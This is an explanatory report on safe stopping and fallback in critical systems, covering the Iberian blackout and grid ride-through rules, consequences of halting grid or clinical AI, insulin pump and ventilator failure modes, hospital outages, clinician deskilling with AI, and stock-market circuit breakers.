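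The panel found that protection at several of the plants tripped below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, or tripped immediately when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Other plants could disconnect without breaking any rule, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. According to an extract from the final report, reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. European incident rules count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

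Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes that cut off customers when the frequency falls. These worked as intended but could not stop the collapse, because they were designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time to do so.

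Who should have kept the voltage down is more contentious. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) emphasises weak voltage control on the Spanish grid and notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies that own power plants, paid for the review, so its focus on the grid is unsurprising. The official panel also made a compatible criticism of the power plants, that several large conventional generators did not reliably absorb as much reactive power as they were supposed to.

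A disconnected power station is usually safe, but the blackout was hard to recover from. Most stations need electricity from the grid to start. The few that can start alone must supply a small area and keep it stable while operators add more customers and generators. Several attempts to do this failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone failures at power plants and local networks slowed the work further. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day.

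The severity of a mass disconnection depends on more than the number of megawatts lost. The data centres that disconnected in Virginia in July 2026 removed about 3,800 MW of load, while Spain lost about 2,500 MW of generation in the 78 seconds before its grid began to separate from Europe's. The voltage on Spain's grid was already close to the level at which plants disconnect, and each loss pushed it closer.

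### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected and working through a short disturbance. The rules usually use a curve to set how long equipment must endure a given voltage or frequency, with less time for more extreme values. Owners may disconnect their equipment to protect it when a disturbance goes beyond the curve.

Engineers once preferred small generators to disconnect quickly during a fault. The 2003 version of IEEE 1547, an American standard for generators on local networks, required this partly because a rooftop panel that kept running could electrify a wire that repair workers thought was dead. As solar power grew, losing thousands of panels at once became a bigger concern, and the 2018 revision requires ride-through, meaning that generators stay connected during brief disturbances. IEEE 2800, published in 2022, does the same for large solar, wind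 and battery plants on the transmission grid. Both standards bind owners only where a regulator or utility adopts them.

NERC's standards are mandatory. PRC-024 originally governed the settings of a plant's protective equipment, so a plant could comply even if its inverters stayed connected but stopped supplying current. A newer standard, PRC-029, which federal regulators approved in 2025, requires inverter-based plants to ride through the disturbance itself.

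None of these standards covered data centres. In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies an alert with recommendations on large loads, after disturbances led to load losses that planning studies had not predicted (NERC, 2026). The replies showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC therefore issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on 4 May 2026. It lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders and testing sites before they open. Companies had until 3 August to report what they were doing, but they faced no penalty if they took no action.

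Regulators are now introducing binding rules. Texas has had ride-through requirements for large electronic loads since 1 August 2026. On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit standards for computational loads by the end of the year. NERC's draft, which covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, has passed an industry ballot, as Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. But PJM expects this first phase to omit minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027.

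*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. PJM (2026) wants ride-through rules for computational loads above 50 MW from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. It says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. However, 50 data centres of 40 MW each would fall below the threshold and could still take 2,000 MW off the grid together.

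### Can riding through damage equipment?

Owners object that staying connected can damage their equipment, and this is sometimes true. An inverter delivering full power at half the normal voltage would have to carry twice the current, which could destroy its electronics. To stay connected safely, it must limit the current and deliver less power. Turbines also cannot run for long at an abnormal frequency.

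Data-centre owners worry about their servers and cooling, because staying connected during a fault, or "riding through" it, lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Savalia writes that switching to batteries costs nothing, while losing a rack of servers "costs everything", so designers chose cautious settings. Some sites need only new settings to ride through faults, but others need design changes that take years, and some installed equipment cannot ride through faults at all.

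The objection is weaker for the Virginia events than for long or severe disturbances. In July 2024 each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the data centres had batteries to power their servers through it. Most of the lasting loss came from the rule that kept sites on backup after the third dip. Without that rule, sites could use their batteries during each dip and return to the grid afterwards, without exposing their servers to low voltage. They would still have to return gradually, because reconnecting 1,000 MW at once would also disturb the grid.

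Regulators have made allowances for equipment that cannot comply. In its 2026 alert, NERC asks for ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations", and PRC-029 exempts some older plants with documented hardware limits. This is fair to the owners, but grid operators then need honest data to keep enough reserve for the sites that will disconnect. According to Savalia, when a site's settings are in doubt, planners in Texas assume that it will disconnect if the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect. This assumption gives owners whose sites can do better a good reason to prove it.

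### If AI used in grid operation stopped

The disconnections at Blue Cut, in Virginia and in Iberia came from protective equipment and controllers with fixed settings, and none of the investigations identified AI as a cause. There appears to be no published case in which halting an AI system used to run a grid has harmed anyone. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and staff use these forecasts to decide which power stations to run. But some battery owners let software, including AI, control when their batteries charge and discharge.

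If a forecasting system stopped, staff could use an older forecast or a simpler model and keep more power stations in reserve. For example, when operators expect 20 GW of solar power at noon, the AI forecast might usually be within 3% and the simpler model within 6%. With the simpler model, they would need about another 600 MW of reserve. That costs money, but they would usually have hours to arrange it.

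Operators also have conventional software that checks what would happen if a line or power station failed. EPRI notes that such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, and that rapid switching can outpace them. Staff can also use telephones and manual controls. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, they carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, and EPRI warns that so many can make it harder to understand the state of the grid. If a grid came to rely on AI to control its voltage, halting the AI could leave it with the manual methods that were too slow in Spain. A simple automatic controller on each shunt reactor would be a better fallback and would not require AI. The European panel recommends automatic control of these reactors anyway.

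Stopping an AI system that controls batteries could affect the grid faster. Suppose one company's system runs 1,000 batteries, each supplying 2 MW, and they all switch off when it stops. The 100 GW grid in the earlier example would lose 2 GW at once, and its frequency would start to fall at 0.15 Hz a second. If each battery instead continued with its last instruction and reduced its output over ten minutes, other power stations would have to add only 200 MW a minute.

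Stopping AI can also disturb a grid that does not use AI, because the computers draw so much power. If a 1 GW data centre abruptly stopped training a model, the grid would lose two-thirds as much load as it did in Virginia in July 2024. Reducing the load over 20 minutes would limit the change to 50 MW a minute. In its 2026 alert, NERC asks planners to find out how quickly each computational load can ramp up and down. Anyone drafting laws on shutting down AI in critical infrastructure would need the same information.

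## Medical devices and clinical AI that stop working

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood. Insulin pumps deliver a fast-acting kind that wears off within a few hours, so someone whose pump stops has little insulin in reserve.

### When an insulin pump stops

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust the pump's dose every few minutes. If only the algorithm stops, for example because the sensor has lost contact, the pump typically returns to a preset rate. If the pump stops, the user gets no insulin, so their glucose rises and their body burns fat in a way that makes the blood acidic. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, can develop within hours and be fatal.

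Suppose a person's preset rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, but after a late meal the algorithm has been giving 1.3. If the algorithm stops for the eight hours they are asleep, they miss 2.4 units and wake up with high glucose. If the pump stops, they miss 10.4 units and may wake up needing hospital treatment.

The preset rate can also be too high. If the algorithm had cut the dose to 0.2 units an hour because glucose was falling, returning to 1 unit an hour could lower glucose enough to make the person unconscious. Some systems therefore stop insulin deliberately. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can suspend delivery when glucose falls below a set level or when it predicts such a fall, according to PlainRecalls, a website that copies official recall records. Suspending delivery briefly protects someone with low glucose, but it can cause ketoacidosis if it lasts too long.

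In 2024, a phone app made insulin pumps stop. Tandem Diabetes Care, an American manufacturer, released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones on 12 February. The app displays information from the company's t:slim X2 pump and gives users some control over it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash repeatedly, and the phone would restart it each time. The resulting Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery, and the pump would shut down sooner than its user expected.

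The recall covered 85,863 devices. By 15 April 2024, the FDA had counted 224 reported injuries, or about one for every 383 devices, and no deaths. Tandem later reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalizations, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The lower figure may leave out unconfirmed reports or cover a different period.

Tandem needed several attempts to fix the problem. In March it told customers to install version 2.7.1 of its app, but in August it warned that batteries might still be draining and released version 2.8.2. An FDA record shows that on 9 October the company asked users to delete the app and reinstall it.

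The pump did not need the phone to deliver insulin, so a fault in the app should not have been able to stop it. If the pump had stopped responding to the phone after too many connection attempts, it would have saved its battery for insulin delivery and the glucose sensor.

### Pumps that stopped because an alarm part failed

Two recalls in 2025 involved parts that only alert the user. In one, Tandem warned in July that a wiring fault in the speaker of some t:slim X2 insulin pumps could trigger an error that stops insulin delivery. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for these pumps lists 59 injuries and no deaths.

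In October, Tandem corrected a software fault in another pump, the Mobi. This pump vibrates to alert its user, and its software checks the electric current through the vibration motor. The software could wrongly detect a motor failure and shut the pump down. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the Mobi reports four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 pumps were affected.

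Presumably the designers made the pumps stop because a pump that cannot alert its user is dangerous. The user may not find out, for example, that a blocked tube has cut off their insulin. But stopping the pump also cuts off the insulin, and does so immediately. The Mobi also stopped communicating with the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the user lost the readings that would have shown their glucose rising.

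It would usually be safer for the pump to continue at the preset rate, sound every working alarm, send a warning to the user's phone and allow a few hours to switch to another source of insulin. Tandem moved partly in this direction after the speaker recall by promising software that would detect a failing speaker earlier and make the pump vibrate persistently.

Some internal faults are a better reason to stop. In February 2026, Medtronic recalled 577 MiniMed 780G pumps because a problem with software timing and communication between processors could suspend insulin delivery, according to PlainRecalls. If a pump's processors cannot check each other, the pump may be unable to track how much insulin it is giving, and a large overdose can kill.

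In its notices on the Tandem pumps, the FDA tells users to have a backup way to deliver insulin, such as a syringe or an injection pen. This works well if the user is awake and notices the alarm. In the app recall, users were also advised to charge the pump before sleeping, since a person who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin for most of the night.

### Fallback modes for automatic treatment

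The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. These include insulin systems and machines that control anaesthesia, oxygen or blood pressure. According to iTeh Standards' *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), the standard applies to several types of controller, including neural networks, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by replacing a simple formula with AI.

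The standard's specifications for such a device include a "fallback mode". The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses this term for the state a device enters after detecting a fault. The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard, though its guidance is not binding.

The best fallback depends on the patient and the treatment. In an example from the FDA, a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor can alert staff and continue at a predetermined rate. Staff then need to know why it changed modes, how to fix the problem, how much of the drug the patient has received, and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it might repeat a dose that a nurse had just injected.

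Switching a pump to a predetermined rate may be dangerous if the patient's condition has changed without anyone noticing. Suppose a patient is slowly bleeding and an automatic pump keeps their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug, so the pressure alarm stays silent. If the pump then loses its sensor and returns to its starting rate, the patient's blood pressure may collapse. The FDA warns that automatic treatment can hide a patient's deterioration. It recommends displaying current and past doses and warning staff when the device is near its limits.

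The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how long users will take to respond and what training they will need. An intensive-care nurse may reach the bed within a minute, but a parent asleep in another room may take much longer. A fallback mode that is safe for five minutes might be adequate in a hospital but not at home.

### Why a ventilator keeps working

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough on their own. Some patients would suffer brain damage or die within minutes if it stopped, so it needs a fail-operational design.

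ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023) sets requirements for ventilators that such patients use at home. If the ventilator loses its connection to a control or monitoring unit, it must keep ventilating the patient and sound an alarm. Baidu's cars in Wuhan, by contrast, may have stopped when they lost contact with the company's server. The standard also recommends that a ventilator lose only its remote functions when someone disconnects it from a computer network under attack. Its clinical functions should keep working, if necessary after one restart.

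Turning off the ventilation must take at least two deliberate actions, so that nobody does it by brushing against a button. The internal battery must last at least two hours if the mains power fails. An alarm must warn the carer at least 15 minutes before all power runs out, and a more urgent one at least five minutes before. These warnings give the carer time to connect another power source or fetch a hand-operated breathing bag.

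If the pressure in the airway gets too high, the ventilator could injure the patient's lungs by carrying on as before. The ISO standard normally requires it to bring the pressure down to baseline within one breath or five seconds, whichever is shorter. It can then continue with the next breath instead of shutting down.

The standard also requires that no single fault disable both a function that controls ventilation and the device that protects the patient if that function fails. As a last resort, if the power fails, the ventilator must let the patient breathe through it unaided. This helps only patients who can still breathe to some extent.

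A device that keeps running despite a fault may give the patient too little air, which is risky if nobody responds to the alarm. People who hear many false alarms tend to silence them. The standard therefore lets the carer pause an alarm for at most two minutes at a time, and forbids any control that turns off all the alarms indefinitely while a patient is connected.

### Hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage

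On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. It was a common-cause stop, since many organisations had installed the same software and received the same update.

That day, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported that some hospitals had noticed little or nothing, while others had problems with medical technology, communications and outside suppliers. Some had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Failures at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals. Staff had to restore many systems by hand.

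A later study in *JAMA Network Open* measured the disruption. The researchers had been regularly checking whether hospitals' internet-facing services responded, and they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they checked, or 34%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, more than a fifth of the outages involved patient-facing services, including systems for viewing health records and monitoring fetuses.

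The study is good evidence that the disruption was widespread, but weaker evidence of what caused each outage. A service might have stopped responding because of a separate Microsoft cloud failure that began the evening before. The method could also miss hospitals whose websites worked but whose ward computers did not. The study did not measure whether patients were harmed at any of the 759 hospitals.

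Hospitals prepare for computer failures with "downtime procedures", under which staff typically write notes and prescriptions on paper, consult saved copies of medication lists, and report urgent test results by telephone. These methods keep basic care going but are slow. If a ward receives 200 test results a day and each takes three minutes to telephone and write down, that alone takes ten hours of staff time. Doctors using paper also get no automatic warning when two drugs interact, and specialists elsewhere cannot see a patient's scans. When the computers are working again, staff must enter the paper records and may make mistakes.

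A procedure written for one failed system may not work when many fail together. A hospital that normally sends patients to a neighbouring hospital during an outage cannot do so if that hospital's systems have failed too. Staff may also be unable to call for help if the phones depend on the crashed computers.

### A hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

Many clinical AI systems only advise staff, so they are easier to stop than a ventilator. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated an AI model from the health-records supplier Epic that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the model had begun giving false alerts because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients.

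Switching off the alerts removed a distraction at a very busy time, along with any correct warnings the model would have given. Staff could still look for sepsis by checking temperature, blood pressure and blood tests. A separate evaluation at the same hospital, which Wong and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, suggests the loss was modest. The model had missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

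The hospital could make this choice fairly safely because its staff had not handed the whole task over to the model. A hospital may also lose an AI without choosing to, for instance if an outside AI service fails. In either case, patients' safety depends on how well staff can do the work without the AI.

### How doctors may lose skill

A Polish study suggests that doctors who use AI can quickly get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

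Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. In the second period, the doctors used AI for some patients but not others. The study covered 19 doctors (The Decoder), each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (The Hospitalist).

Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be much smaller than six points.

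The main objection is that this was an observational study. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients' ages. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of detection were still 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI. But this adjustment cannot account for differences between patients that nobody recorded.

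Another result partly supports this objection. Even with AI in the second period, the doctors did not find adenomas significantly more often than they had without it in the first. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or the doctors may have been looking less carefully, with the AI making up for some of what they missed. They may also have been busier in the second period, and tired doctors may miss more.

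The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk as saying that the decrease, which they saw in several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". This consistency makes it less likely that one unusual clinic or doctor produced the result, but it does not rule out a change that affected all the centres, such as a shift in which patients sought examinations.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost much skill. Someone who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They might instead search the screen less actively because they are used to the software marking adenomas for them. This habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI. The FDA's guidance on automatic treatment lists skill degradation as a separate hazard from complacency, which is a tendency to monitor technology less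 carefully because one trusts it. A reminder may be enough to correct complacency, but regaining lost skill requires practice.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it and measure how quickly any difference between the groups disappeared. It should also include trainees and more than one AI system, since the Polish study covered only experienced doctors and a single system, as The Decoder notes. Trainees might do worse, because someone who has always worked with AI may never learn to manage without it.

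### Why switching off can become harder

If doctors do lose skill, switching off an AI becomes more harmful over time, even if the AI never improves. Suppose a clinic using AI finds adenomas in 30% of its patients. If its doctors would still find them in 28.4% without AI, then switching it off for 1,000 patients would mean missing adenomas in 16 more of them. If the doctors' unaided rate has fallen to 22.4%, the number rises to 76.

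The loss of skill could also lead a clinic to keep using a faulty AI. Suppose an update makes the software worse, so that doctors using it find adenomas in only 25% of patients. If the clinic's doctors would find them in 28.4% without it, the clinic should switch it off immediately. But if the doctors have lost skill and would find them in only 22.4%, patients are better off with the faulty AI until the doctors regain their skill or the supplier fixes the software.

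A colonoscopy clinic usually has a third option, which is to postpone examinations for a few days. Adenomas generally take years to become cancer, so a short delay does little harm to most patients. Doctors treating a stroke or sepsis cannot wait for the software to be restored, so their ability to work without it matters more.

Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI. While practising, doctors may miss adenomas that the software would have marked. A clinic could reduce this risk by running the software silently and having it show doctors anything they missed before the examination ends. The clinic would also learn how many adenomas its doctors find unaided, and could use that figure to decide whether to cancel appointments the next time the AI fails.

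## Market circuit breakers and trading halts

Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast, often for only 15 minutes, under rules called circuit breakers. Traders know the threshold in advance, so they may sell faster as the market approaches it. Automatic shutdowns in refineries and power stations do not have this effect, because the pressure in a pipeline does not rise faster when a valve is about to close.

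### What a halt is for

Many investors buy shares partly with borrowed money, and their brokers require them to keep a minimum stake of their own, called margin. Suppose an investor has $100,000 of shares, owes the broker $66,000, and must own at least 30% of the account outright. If the shares fall by 7%, to $93,000, the investor's stake shrinks to $27,000, or 29%. Paying the broker $900 would bring it back to 30%. If the money does not arrive in time, the broker has to sell $3,000 of the shares instead, which pushes prices down a little and may put other investors in the same position.

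A halt gives brokers time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more margin, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. It also gives potential buyers time to find out whether any news justifies the fall in prices. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to. It describes halts as the standard but poorly understood remedy for such runs.

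A trading halt harms people who have a good reason to sell. A fund that needs cash today, or a trader who wants to get rid of a risk, has to hold the shares until trading resumes and cannot know what they will be worth by then.

### The American rules since 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review of the circuit breaker rules by exchanges and trading firms, a presidential task force argued that planned halts were better than waiting for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The first rules, from 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

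The exchanges later raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points and shortened the halts. But by 27 October 1997, share prices had risen so much that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The Dow reached that level at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, it had fallen another 200 points and the market closed for the day. The halt was in effect a false stop. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

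The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%, which led to the opposite error, a failure to halt trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in total and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The fall was too small to halt the market, and even a 10% fall would not have done so, because the first threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The exchanges responded by lowering the thresholds and applying them until later in the day. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its previous closing value.

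| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt the market only once a day.

Separate rules called "limit up-limit down" forbid trades in an individual security outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the band as 5% either way for large companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for other securities. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors,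 the bands double for many securities in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

The bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010 without stopping the whole market. A price can still fall in stages on real bad news, because the band moves down with the average price.

### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January.

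| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index is down 5% and trading pauses | About 1:12 p.m. | About 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | About 1:27 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index is down 7% and the market closes | About 1:34 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |

On 4 January, the index's loss reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed from the pause, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). On 7 January, the session lasted half an hour, including a 15-minute pause. The securities regulator suspended the scheme the same day.

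When trading resumed after each pause, the index was down about 5%, and a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. On 7 January, that meant losing nearly the whole trading day. Anyone who thought they might need to sell had a strong reason to sell in the first minute.

The speed of the second fall does not prove that the circuit breaker caused it. Investors presumably had reasons to sell before the first pause, and waiting 15 minutes would not have removed those reasons. But the scheme was too sensitive for an emergency measure, since it closed the market on two of its first four days. The American halts of 1997 had followed much the same course, with a second threshold close to the first and a closure for the rest of the day.

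### The magnet effect

The "magnet effect" is a tendency for prices to move faster towards a threshold as they get closer to it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) attributes this to traders bringing their sales forward. Suppose a fund has to sell 60,000 shares today and plans to sell 10,000 an hour. If a halt looks likely, it is safer to sell them all now. Buyers who would have taken 10,000 shares an hour at close to the current price will take 60,000 at once only at a discount, and that discount may itself bring the price to the threshold.

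In Chen and his co-authors' model, a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics and everyone has the same information. In the simplest version, two groups of investors trade a single stock continuously for one day, and the stock pays out its value at the end of the day. The groups disagree about how fast that value will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of the stock. Both groups have logarithmic preferences, so they never accept any risk of losing everything. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

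While the market is open, the optimists can safely hold shares with borrowed money because they can sell some whenever the price falls. Once it closes they cannot, and a large enough drop in value would wipe them out. They therefore have to repay their loans before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists. Without a circuit breaker, the price *S* is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations:

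*S* = 1 / (*w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*)

Here *A* is the optimists' valuation, *B* is the pessimists', and *w* is the optimists' share of all wealth. At the moment of closure, *S* falls to *B*, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimists own.

The draft's figures give a rough illustration. The stock's value moves by about 3% on a typical day, the optimists own 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists expect the value to grow two percentage points less per day than the optimists expect. If the value in the morning is 100, the price is about 99.8, and a 5% circuit breaker closes the market when the price reaches 94.8. A quarter of the way through the day, the pessimists value the stock at 1.5% less than the optimists. The market therefore closes once bad news has reduced the value to 96.2, because 98.5% of 96.2 is 94.8. Without a circuit breaker, the same news would have left the price at about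 95.9, a fall of just under 4%.

The extra fall happens gradually because investors anticipate the closure. Each piece of bad news lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a closure is now more likely. In the model, this raises volatility at the threshold to 6% a day, almost double what it would be without a circuit breaker. Greater volatility also makes a closure more likely. If a price is 1% above the threshold and moves randomly with a volatility of 3% a day, it has about a 23% chance of reaching the threshold within half an hour. At 4.5% a day, halfway to the model's 6% peak, the chance is 42%.

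The model leaves out the main arguments for halts. Its investors never need time to find information or raise margin, and no faulty trading program floods the market with orders, so a halt has little to fix. Chen and colleagues present the model as a benchmark for measuring the harm halts do. They still found one benefit, since a closure limits how much investors with mistaken beliefs can lose in a day. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm if they trade mainly to share risk, and may do good if they are mostly speculating irrationally.

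The result also depends on the closure lasting for the rest of the day. Over 15 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day, the two groups' valuations would differ by less than 0.1%, so by this reasoning a short pause should lower the price very little. The model is therefore a better guide to China's closure at 7% than to the American pause at the same level. The 2017 draft also tests a version in which prices move in small steps, so that investors can keep some of their loans during a closure. In that version, a circuit breaker raises the price and reduces volatility if the optimists own enough of the wealth.

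### August 2015: more than a thousand small halts

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen in Asia, American markets opened sharply lower. Exchanges paused individual securities 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

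Some of these funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, said the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, as quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015). Professional traders called market makers normally prevent this. If a fund with $100 of holdings trades at $80, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the same holdings and keep the difference. But the market maker has to know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them. At 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the official start of trading, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

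Late openings cannot explain all the price swings, because a large fund that tracked Nasdaq-listed companies also swung wildly, even though Nasdaq had opened all its stocks on time. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that pausing a stock might not improve trading in that stock, but that in falling markets it helped keep trouble from spreading to other stocks. This protection may be weaker when so many securities stop trading at once that traders no longer know what the rest are worth.

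The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. The S&P 500's published value fell by only 5.2% because the index used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%, and its holdings were down 8% at current prices, which was enough for a halt. The rule failed to stop the market because it relied on a misleading measurement, as operators did with the level gauge at Texas City.

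It is less clear that a halt would have helped. The fund reached its lowest price by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt at the lowest price would have kept investors from trading during the whole recovery, but it would also have given the New York exchange time to open more of its stocks.

### How a paused stock reopens

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, thought a lack of coordination between exchanges after the pauses might have added to the volatility. An exchange reopens a stock with an auction. It collects orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Before the reforms, the auction price on the NYSE Arca exchange had to be within 3% of the last price for a security worth more than $50. If sellers were willing to accept less, many of their orders would be left unfilled and could immediately push the price low enough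 to trigger another pause. Other exchanges could start trading the stock after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not found a price.

The SEC approved two changes in January 2017. The first, set out in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), normally requires other exchanges to wait for the main exchange to reopen a halted stock, however long that takes. If the main exchange has a technical fault, the others may reopen the stock without it.

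The second change, set out for NYSE Arca in the Federal Register (2017), lets the auction price move further the longer the pause lasts. Suppose a stock hits its lower limit of $95 and pauses for five minutes. The first auction can go no lower than $90.25, which is 5% below that limit. If the orders point to a price of $84, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the minimum to $85.50. That is still above $84, so it extends the pause again and lowers the minimum to $80.75. The stock can now reopen at $84 as soon as the orders match. Trading therefore resumes after five minutes when the fall is small, but buyers have more than ten minutes after a large fall to notice that the stock is cheap.

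### March 2020: four halts in ten days

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the American market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by the 7% needed to trigger it on four days.

| Date | Trading stopped | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
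| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

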